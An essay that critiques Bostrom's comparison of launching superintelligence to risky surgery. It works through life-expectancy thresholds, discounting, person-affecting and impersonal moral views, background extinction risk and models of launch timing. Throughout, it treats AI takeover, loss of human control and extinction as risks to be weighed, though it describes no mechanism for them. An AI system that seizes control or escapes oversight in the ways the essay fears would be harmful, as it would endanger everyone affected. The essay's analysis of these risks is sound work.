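Bostrom's patient has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she might live for several more months. Her risk of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but it grows gradually and accumulates over time. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, she gains many years in better health.

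The patient stands for everyone now alive, and the disease for ageing, illness and other ordinary causes of death. The operation is the launch of superintelligence, which Bostrom thinks could bring cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health. The patient might also delay the operation in case a more skilful surgeon becomes available, just as humanity might delay the launch to wait for better safety research.

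Refusal is unsafe because of background mortality, the ordinary yearly chance of dying from age, disease or accident. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their title that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". At the current worldwide death rate of about 0.78 percent a year, people who never touch the revolver build up its one in six chance of death in 23 years. (For the people now alive it will take less time, because they are getting older.)

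The comparison makes superintelligence look better than it should in one respect, because surgeons have performed bypass operations for decades and know how many patients die, while nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. A closer match would be an operation that no surgeon has tried and that might not cure the disease. Dying patients do volunteer for such operations, and they can be right to. But they would want to know how far to trust the surgeon's estimate of the risk, and estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from below 0.01 percent to one in three.

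### How much risk a longer life can justify

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. In his model, the average person has 40 years left without it, which is roughly the worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. With it, the yearly chance of dying falls to about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

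Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 97 percent. At a 5 percent risk, people would have 1,330 years left on average. With Hunt and Yampolskiy's revolver, which has rounds in five of its six chambers, they would still have an average of 233 years left, almost six times what they have now.

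Bostrom also gives a general version:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

- m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence. A life expectancy of 40 years makes it 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is how good a year of life is now.
- q₁ is how good a year of life would be after a successful launch.

If someone's yearly chance of dying never changes, their life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. The life people have now is therefore worth q₀ ÷ m₀, and the life they would gain is worth q₁ ÷ m₁. The formula is the same acceptance rule as for a gamble for money, except that the prize is years of life.

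With such a long life as the prize, quality hardly matters. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent, and if it were ten times as good, to 99.7 percent. The number of extra years matters far more. If success brought only 20 of them, perhaps because ageing itself proved incurable, the threshold would fall to one third:

1 − 40 ÷ 60 = 33 percent

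That is two rounds in a six-chamber revolver, and it happens to equal Turner's estimate of the danger.

Bostrom has warned against reading 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that the figure is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy. Someone might care about other things, or might not value every year of life equally.

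### When later years count for less

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, the rate Bostrom uses most, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of the longer life from 35 times that of the life people already have to less than twice as much.

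In Bostrom's fuller models, each additional year of life also counts for less than the one before, so a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different combinations of these assumptions. The first two rows are Bostrom's own results. The others are calculated with formulas from his appendices and agree with his tables, which cover only a few fixed levels of risk.

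| How people value the years | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life is twice as good after launch | 99% | 67% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| 3% discount rate, extra years worth less | 35% | 11% |
| All three adjustments | 61% | 47% |

An optimist who discounts the future should put more weight on how good life would become than on how long it would last. The better life would begin on the first day after the launch, while most of the extra centuries are too far away to count for much.

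The lowest figure in the table, 11 percent, is below the revolver's one in six. On Bostrom's terms, someone who expects only 20 extra years, no better than the present ones, and who discounts at 3 percent and values extra years less, should refuse to play Russian roulette for them. The same person should still accept a 5 percent risk.

One simplification makes the discounted figures too high. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years but is about three times the real death rate. Most real deaths come later, in old age. The timing matters only when later years are discounted, because placing too many deaths in the near future then undervalues the lives people already have. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the threshold in the third row would be 28 percent instead of 44, and the true figure is probably somewhere between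 the two.

The thresholds are also averages, and the risk a person should accept depends on how long they have left to live. If success adds 20 years of life and every year counts equally, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80 percent, while a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He writes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. But a hospital can operate only on patients who are dying, while a launch exposes everyone to the risk at once.

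### Whether people would get 1,400 years, or want them

One LessWrong commenter complained that the 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, since Bostrom could just as easily have picked a million or a billion. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added, correctly, that his fuller models do not depend on it much. With a 3 percent discount rate, even living forever would raise the threshold only from 44 to 45 percent.

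Who would get the extra years matters more. Another commenter pointed out that the treatments might go only to billionaires, of whom there are about 3,000. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the threshold would fall from 97 percent to about one in 78,000. The result is more troubling in the less extreme case where 1 percent of people get the treatment. Average life expectancy would rise to almost 54 years, and the formula would allow a 25 percent risk of death for everyone, including the 99 percent who would gain nothing. Bostrom mentions that some countries and people might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of the paper.

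He also assumes that a launch can fail only by killing people. A commenter argued that a near miss could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people kept control of superintelligence and held everyone else in permanent servitude. The formula can include this outcome. Suppose launching carries a 5 percent risk of death and a separate risk of 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching is still better than never launching unless the risk of misery exceeds 46 percent. If each year of misery were ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, the limit would be 8 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think extreme suffering outweighs almost any amount of happiness.

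Some people think a life of about 70 years is enough, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. This view would put a ceiling on how much a longer life can be worth, as a γ of 2 does for money. A healthy 30-year-old who already expects to reach 70 would then gain little from a launch except a better life in the meantime, and could lose a great deal.

Bostrom replies that people hold this view because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Even very sick old people, then, value their time highly. The study is good evidence against the idea that life loses its value at 70, but much weaker evidence that anyone would gamble their remaining years for a chance at another thousand.

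Häggström thinks hardly anyone would. If you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, he writes, they wouldn't say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. They would more likely find the question absurd. He expects the reply that people are confused about their own interests and that the calculation shows what they ought to want, and he calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers people very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

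The 95 percent figure isn't a fair summary of Bostrom's position, because it comes from a case with no discounting and no progress in safety research. With a 3 percent discount rate and still no safety progress, his table has "never" in that column. Many people would presumably accept a 1 percent risk from an operation sure to save their life. Their refusal of Häggström's offer may come partly from disbelief that anyone could deliver the thousand years, but some of it surely reflects things they care about that the calculation leaves out, such as the world not ending.

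### Operating later, or with a different treatment

A heart patient rarely has to choose between surgery this afternoon and no surgery ever. The 97 percent threshold is based on only those two options, so a launch can meet it and still be a serious mistake.

Suppose the risk is 30 percent today, and ten years of safety research would cut it to 5 percent. Launching now gives people 980 years on average, so the formula approves. At the current death rate, about 92 percent of people would survive the wait. Their average, counting those who die before the launch as gaining nothing, would be

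0.925 × 0.95 × 1,400 ≈ 1,230 years

So waiting is worth about 250 more years per person than launching now, even without counting the ten years of waiting. A developer who cites the 97 percent threshold has shown only that operating is better than never treating the disease.

Bostrom makes the same point himself. Within his assumptions, comparing launching with never launching is only a first step, and most of the paper is about when to launch, including the value of safety tests and a short pause just before deployment.

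Several LessWrong commenters said that medicine, narrower kinds of AI or more intelligent human researchers might achieve the same cures without superintelligence, and that Bostrom had not estimated the chance of this. He models what would happen if medicine improved, but he assumes the improvement and does not say how likely it is.

The go/no-go formula gives a simple answer. If a person has a chance c of living to see ordinary medicine deliver the same 1,400 years, the threshold becomes

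(1 − c) × 97 percent

Someone who thinks they have a one-half chance of getting the cure anyway should accept a risk of up to 49 percent. A person would have to be about 95 percent sure of getting it anyway to refuse a 5 percent risk for this reason alone, and few people alive today could be that confident. But this again compares launching now with never launching. The possibility of a medical breakthrough is a much better reason to wait than to refuse permanently, because it makes waiting less deadly.

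Bostrom told the commenters that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to give people more time, though he thinks it has been slow. They also suggested cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is at least a decent chance that today's methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone has signed up.

### The people who would never live

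These calculations all reflect a person-affecting view, meaning they count only what happens to people alive today. An impersonal view counts all the lives a choice affects, including those that may never begin.

The person-affecting view is not just selfishness. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version of it that tests whether any particular person could object to an act out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object to someone who fails to rescue them, but if a couple decide against having a happy child, there is nobody to object. Applied to extinction, the test counts the eight billion people who would die but not the people who would then never live.

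In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes a difficulty for the strictest versions of the view. If a woman called Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease and live to 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would probably be well worth living.

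Decisions about AI raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because any large change in history alters who meets whom and which children they have. A supporter of the person-affecting view can answer that if somebody is going to exist anyway, it is better that they live to 80. This gives Clare a reason to wait without giving anyone a duty to have children, and it leaves Bostrom's calculations about extinction unchanged.

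The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a more awkward problem in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*. A standard defence of such views assumes that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing. These assumptions imply that creating happy people isn't good, but also that creating miserable people isn't bad. The second conclusion, which almost everyone rejects, matters here because a launch could go wrong by leaving future generations in misery without killing anyone.

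Bostrom himself took the impersonal view in his most influential work. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a billion equally good years. One percentage point of extinction risk then means an average loss of 10 million years, so removing it would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. On the person-affecting view, if the technology would end ordinary deaths, the longest delay worth accepting to remove the same risk is about 15 months.

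Häggström quotes him as saying in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. At that rate, a 5 percent risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 500 trillion lives, more than a million times the 400 million expected deaths among people now alive.

The benefit of a launch is also smaller on the impersonal view. In *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius compares longer lives with new generations. He explains that neither is better in itself on theories that count only total welfare. One woman living for 1,400 years has about as much life as 17 or 18 people living for 80 years each, one after another. On such theories, a launch that gave existing people 1,400 years would therefore improve the world only if it made lives better or more numerous.

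The impersonal view also has uncomfortable implications. It can require people alive now to make enormous sacrifices for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and it can favour creating a larger number of happy new people over saving existing ones. A critic who uses this view against AI developers has to accept these implications or explain how to avoid them.

### What most people care about

The debate on LessWrong was largely about which view is closer to what people really value. One commenter called the person-affecting stance, as Bostrom uses it, "deeply sociopathic" and proposed asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Practically any politician would call that a catastrophe, but it would count as no loss in Bostrom's calculations.

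The same commenter applied the argument to earlier generations. They too were all going to die, so by the same reasoning they should have gambled humanity's future on any decent chance of immortality, and the people alive today might never have existed. Bostrom could answer that earlier generations had no credible treatment to gamble on, but that only means they were lucky not to have one.

Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend far more on comforts for living people than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave their debts to later generations. Another commenter supported him by citing the survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad.

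Both sides may be right, because most people seem to mix the two views. They care mainly about people alive now but would still like humanity to continue. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as some number of extra years of their own life. They would lose that value too if a launch failed, but keep it if there were never a launch, assuming that humanity would otherwise survive. The table gives the highest risk such a person should accept if all years count equally.

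| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 40 | 94% | 20% |
| 400 | 76% | 4.3% |
| 4,000 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 | 3.3% | 0.05% |

Someone in the second row values humanity's survival as much as all their remaining years, so they would be just about willing to die for it. If success brings only 20 extra years, someone who cares ten times as much as that person should refuse a 5 percent risk. If it brings 1,400 years, they would have to care hundreds of times as much to refuse. So a fairly ordinary concern for the future can outweigh a modest medical gain, but not an enormous one unless the distant years of a long life count for less.

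Concern for the future also delays the launch. A commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In a case with a 20 percent initial risk, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away, and those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

### The missing "if"

Bostrom told commenters that he would not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might have a place in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions that gives weight to several moral theories. He left the impersonal analysis for future work, which he admits might never get done. The paper also ignores what he calls arcane matters, such as the possibility that people live in a computer simulation. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, lists ways a pause could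 backfire, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause". He argues that if anyone objects to the conclusions, Bostrom can say he was not recommending them, only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström still holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, at a time when people who run AI companies might act on it. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

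Some commenters objected more to the wording. Bostrom concludes that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. When they said he should have stated such an important assumption up front, he asked whether he could have put it any earlier than the title, which ends "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". A commenter answered that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the title that the paper leaves that concern out.

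The commenters have the stronger argument. Bostrom is open about working out what follows from a single moral view, which is normal in philosophy, but he states the sentence people will remember, the one about surgery and Russian roulette, as a general truth. His confidence also differs between the two versions of the paper. On LessWrong he calls it "plausible" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy, while on his website he calls it "clear".

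### When the patient, the family and the hospital die together

When a patient dies on the operating table, her husband and children live on, and the hospital continues to treat other people. She relies on this when she agrees to the operation, and she may write a will or ask her sister to look after the children. If the launch of superintelligence fails, the children, the sister and the surgeon die too.

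Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares blurs two meanings of "everyone dies." If nobody builds superintelligence, all eight billion people now alive will die at different times over about a century, and others will take their place. If somebody builds it and it kills everyone, nobody will replace them. Each person now alive dies in both cases, but humanity ends only in the second.

This matters even to someone who cares only about people now alive, because many of them want things to continue after they die. They want their children to grow old, and perhaps their language or home town to survive. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher writing on LessWrong, and Häggström both object that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores what they want.

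Bostrom expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might prefer an earlier one for hers. That is reasonable when the question is whose needs should decide the date, but his argument doesn't address the wish that somebody survives, which the grandmother and the grandson may well share.

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die in the launch. One commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then score the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain version monstrous, though it is arguably less bad because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

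At a 5 percent risk, the equivalent would be a surgeon who kills one patient in 20 to cure the other 19. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that a lottery in which some people win and many die creates great inequality. Those are good reasons to dislike the version in which deaths are certain more, but they do not explain why it should make no difference whether anyone survives.

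So the better comparison depends on who the patient is. For an 80-year-old with heart failure who is thinking only of herself, surgery is a much better comparison than Russian roulette. Surgery also fits if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive will live, although a sensible patient would then ask whether the operation would be safer in a year before agreeing to it. For people who also want their children and humanity to outlast them, the closest comparison is an operation that risks the whole family's lives at once. They might accept it, but only if the risk were much lower or the benefit much larger.

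On the impersonal view, Russian roulette is a closer analogy than surgery. Individuals die, but births replace them, so humanity as a whole is like a healthy player who could put the revolver down.

That holds only if humanity is healthy. Bostrom also mentions a continuing risk of extinction from technologies other than AI. He expects this risk to grow and thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce it. If the risk is high enough, humanity is also like a sick patient, and even someone who cares mainly about future generations might choose to develop superintelligence.

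## Extinction risks that exist without advanced AI

Background extinction risk is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than advanced AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus. In the surgery comparison, humanity is healthy if this risk is low. Background risk accumulates for as long as people wait, while launch risk comes only once, at deployment. Some writers call background risk a state risk, because it comes from staying in a vulnerable state, and launch risk a step or transition risk.

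The distinction gives developers another way to argue that refusing isn't safe. If a well-behaved superintelligence would bring the background risk down for good, humanity could pay the launch risk once and stop paying the yearly one. This argument is about the species, so it can appeal even to someone who takes the impersonal view and isn't moved by the prospect of longer lives. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Carl Shulman, whose reasons for expecting a safer future appear in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, adds that AI police systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. (Unless people could still change the rules, that sounds rather like the permanent loss of control that critics fear.)

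### How large the background risk is

The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord compared the century's total risk, which he put at one in six, to Russian roulette. His figures are for existential catastrophe, so estimates for extinction alone would be lower.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
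| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for by far the largest share of the risk. The other rows add up to about 9 percent for the century, or a little under 0.1 percent a year. (Subtracting AI's 10 points from the total gives only about 7 percent because Ord rounds his figures.) Without AI, Ord's estimates are equivalent to playing Russian roulette once a century with one round in about 11 chambers. More than half of the 9 percent comes from dangers that are unknown or highly speculative.

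Only the estimate for natural causes is based on a long track record. Ord explained the reasoning in episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if the natural extinction risk had been 1 percent in each, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. A review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his upper limit as one in 2,000 per century. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall put natural risk below one in 870,000 per year.

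No such argument works for nuclear weapons, which are about 80 years old, or for viruses that nobody has built yet. Ord considers engineered pandemics hundreds of times more dangerous than natural ones because a natural virus evolves to spread and kills its host only as far as that helps, whereas a person designing a weapon might be trying to kill everyone. That is a good reason to rank engineered pandemics higher, but his estimate of one in 30 doesn't follow from it and is a personal judgement, much like a p(doom).

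In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenarios and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He thought the changes in risk from pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new risk estimates, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

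Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10 percent estimate for AI combines a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20 percent chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future. The 20 percent is his estimate of the launch risk, and it is higher than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette.

### When waiting becomes more dangerous than launching

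Bostrom's paper cites a simple 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against the background risk of extinction while waiting. In the model, the only goal is to maximise humanity's chance of survival. A successful launch makes humanity permanently safe, and a failed one kills everyone. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk of h a year, while safety research reduces the launch risk, p, at a proportional rate of s a year.

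Suppose h is 0.1 percent, close to Ord's figure without AI, and s is 10 percent. If the launch risk is now 5 percent, a year's wait lowers it by about half a percentage point and adds about a tenth of a point of background risk, so people should wait. As the launch risk falls, each further year removes less of it. The gain and the cost are equal when

s × p = h × (1 − p)

The factor (1 − p) is there because a nuclear war before the launch costs humanity its future only if the launch would have succeeded. Solving for p gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

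p = h ÷ (s + h) = 0.001 ÷ 0.101 ≈ 1 percent

At this rate, the launch risk would take about 16 years to fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. Waiting that long would lower the total chance of extinction from the 5 percent of launching today to about 2.6 percent, with 1.6 points coming from the wait and 1 point from the launch.

By this calculation, people should not launch now if the risk is 5 percent, and the case for waiting is even stronger at Ord's 20 percent, where the best wait is 30 years. But they should launch at 1 percent, which is a million times Russell's yearly limit of one in 100 million. If natural dangers such as asteroids were the only background risk, at one in 870,000 a year, people should wait until the launch risk fell to about one in 87,000. That is far stricter than 1 percent but still more than 1,000 times Russell's limit. An extremely strict limit makes sense only if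 waiting does almost no harm.

The rate of safety progress matters as much as the background. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a high launch risk is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it. Suppose safety research cut the launch risk by only 0.5 percent of its level each year. The threshold would then be

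0.001 ÷ (0.005 + 0.001) = 1 in 6

Humanity should then accept the exact odds of Russian roulette, because safety research would be too slow to justify the wait. A critic who wants a delay therefore has to be somewhat optimistic about safety research, or about finding another way to survive. (The model also assumes a steady rate of progress, while real researchers may learn a great deal at some moments and little at others.)

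An error in the background risk estimate also changes how long people should wait before launching. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, which reassesses Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and AI, argues that their accuracy matters even if the true risks are still higher than anyone would like. In Binder's model, if the background risk were ten times lower than Ord's figures imply, people should wait until the launch risk fell to 0.1 percent, which would take 39 years from a starting risk of 5 percent.

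### The same formula for one person's life

The result changes completely when h stands for a person's own chance of dying. Bostrom's figure for that is 2.5 percent a year, and the threshold becomes

0.025 ÷ (0.1 + 0.025) = 20 percent

Someone who faces a 5 percent launch risk has the best chance of living to see a successful launch if they launch immediately. The table applies the formula to several yearly risks. In every row, safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year.

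| What the person deciding wants to avoid | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch when the risk is down to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, natural causes only | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 84 years | 98 years |
| Human extinction, Ord's causes without AI | 0.1% | 1% | 16 years | 30 years |
| Their own death, at the present worldwide death rate | 0.78% | 7% | none | 10 years |
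| The destruction of their country, if they fear a war | 1% | 9% | none | 8 years |
| Their own death, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 20% | none | none |

Much of the dispute about timing comes from the difference between the second row and the last. Two people can agree that the launch risk is 5 percent and that research will reduce it by a tenth each year, but one will want to wait 16 years while the other wants to launch today. Better evidence about AI may not resolve this, because they disagree about whose survival counts. Waiting also has a downside for people alive now, since at the current death rate nearly a billion people would die of ordinary causes during those 16 years.

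The row about a threatened country should worry critics. A government that believes it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year has a selfish reason to launch at a risk nine times higher than humanity should accept, even if its scientists fully understand the danger.

The personal version has a weakness, because it treats the years before the launch as if they were worth nothing. It counts only whether a person reaches the launch and survives it. For someone who expects 1,400 years afterwards, this is nearly harmless, since a decade more or less hardly matters. For someone who expects a smaller prize, the ordinary years before the launch are a large part of what they stand to lose. If V is a person's life expectancy after a successful launch and every year counts equally, the corrected threshold is

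p = (h − 1/V) ÷ (s + h)

With 1,400 years it falls only slightly, from 20 to 19.4 percent. With 60 years, 20 more than the average person has now, it falls to 6.7 percent, and with 50 years to 4 percent. So if the risk starts at 5 percent, a person who expects only ten extra years should wait about two years instead of launching at once. As with the life-expectancy thresholds, the case for haste depends on a very large medical benefit.

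The extinction version ignores the years before the launch as well, which is easier to defend if humanity's future could last millions of years.

### Whether the dangerous period will end

If the background risk stays above some positive minimum forever, humanity is certain to die out eventually. Binder's model then implies that even a launch with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone would be better than never launching. This conclusion fails if people can bring the background risk close to zero by other means.

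The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Ord believes that humanity is in such a period and that it can last only a few centuries. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 16 percent, so humanity is unlikely to live with that risk for long. It will either reduce the risk or die out, and the calculation doesn't show which is more likely.

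Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued since 2020 that economic growth can help end the dangerous period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. Humanity has to pass through the dangerous levels to reach the safe ones. If it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the risk. If it stops at a dangerous level, the yearly risk never goes away and catastrophe becomes certain. The paper notes that returning to 1924 technology might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

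They suggest that later levels might be safer because, as in Jones's models, people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls. In their main model, it falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the risk aversion coefficient, is above 1.

In one illustration, γ is 1.5 and today's extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65 percent, and skipping ten years of technological development raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Under the acceptance rule, that improvement would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1.1 percent. So even on these assumptions, a superintelligence that only sped up progress by a decade would not justify a 5 percent launch risk; it would also have to make the world much safer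 directly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim that their main result covers launches. They discuss an earlier "Russian roulette" model, published by Jones in 2016, in which the danger comes from developing each new technology. In that model, developing a technology in 2030 instead of 2040 leaves the odds unchanged, and only stopping before the next one reduces the total risk. They find that for such dangers, faster progress can raise the total risk, lower it or make no difference.

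Their case for growth also assumes that everything speeds up together and that governments respond well. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a pace that growth doesn't affect, and accelerating technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Critics of AI companies have a similar fear, that AI systems will become more powerful faster than researchers learn to control them.

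The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think technology has made the world dangerous should expect more advanced technology to make it more dangerous still, unless they can explain what will change. He considers three explanations:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and he doubts that better institutions could achieve enough. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people joined all the others in a single state, its government would answer to 20 times as many people, so extinction would matter at most 20 times as much to it.
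- Growth may make people willing to pay for safety. He calls this one of the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version treats consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about technology itself. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a country that can push asteroids away from the Earth can push them towards it. And each country would rather let others pay.
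- People may settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model, in which technology drives the risk, avoids his criticism of the earlier one. That seems right for the objection about consumption, but the objection that governments won't do what is best remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

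Thorstad uses these doubts to argue that people who believe the risk is high have less reason to think reducing it is overwhelmingly important. If each century carries a 20 percent risk forever, the expected future is worth only about four more centuries like this one. At Ord's estimate of 9 percent without AI, it is worth about ten. On the impersonal view, a percentage point of launch risk would then shorten humanity's future by about ten years on average, compared with ten million years if humanity would otherwise last a billion.

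Critics of the developers who say that a failed launch would destroy an enormous future have to believe that the background risk will fall. If it will fall without superintelligence, they can reasonably say that humanity doesn't need superintelligence. With the 65 percent chance of survival from the illustration above, never launching would be better than any launch with a risk above 35 percent. But if only superintelligence can lower the background risk, the enormous future is itself a reason to launch eventually.

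Thorstad doesn't settle this, because he mentions the possibility that AI will end the perils only in a footnote, where he says it raises too many questions for one paper. Under Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one commenter complained that this possibility is the main reason most people believe the perils will end. Another answered that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything forever is popular in a few subcultures and "severely unproven". Both comments seem fair, because the developers' argument depends mostly on this idea and nobody has tested it.

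### When AI raises the other risks

AI can change the background risk, but the timing calculation treats the two as independent. Ord said in 2024 that language models were making it easier for people to learn how to engineer and release a dangerous virus. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will try. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI might also enable swarms of autonomous drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war.

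If such systems raised the background risk tenfold, to 1 percent a year, the launch threshold would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent, and the 16-year wait that applies when the risk starts at 5 percent would disappear. Bostrom similarly prefers to keep any pause short once systems have reached that stage. He adds that a pause could expose people to the dangers of existing AI for longer.

This argument is sound once the dangerous systems are in use, but letting developers use it in advance would be perverse, because a company could then strengthen its own case for launching superintelligence by releasing tools for making bioweapons. The sensible response is to avoid that stage or make it safer. A pause that began before such systems spread would keep the background risk much lower, and so make waiting much less dangerous.

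People can also reduce the background risk without superintelligence. Ord is enthusiastic about genetic sequencing that could detect a new virus in wastewater before anyone has symptoms, and about filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean the air in offices and schools. These measures work against new viruses and are of little use to an attacker. If measures like these halved the background risk to 0.05 percent a year, the best time to wait before launching, starting from a 5 percent launch risk, would increase from 16 years to 23. Ord also thinks that language models will increase the danger of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities from future systems. Developers could do this without launching superintelligence.

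## Repeated rounds, learning and the option to stop later

Someone who keeps playing Russian roulette will almost certainly die, however good the odds in each round. Critics fear that humanity will take repeated risks with AI in the same way.

If every round carries the same risk p, and one round has no effect on the next, the chance of dying within n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten rounds at 5 percent carry a 40 percent risk of death:

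1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 33 percent over 40 years, the same as pulling the trigger once with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. To keep the total risk over ten launches down to 5 percent, each launch could carry a risk of only about half a percent. Anyone who calls a 5 percent risk acceptable therefore has to say whether they mean the risk from one launch or from all of them combined.

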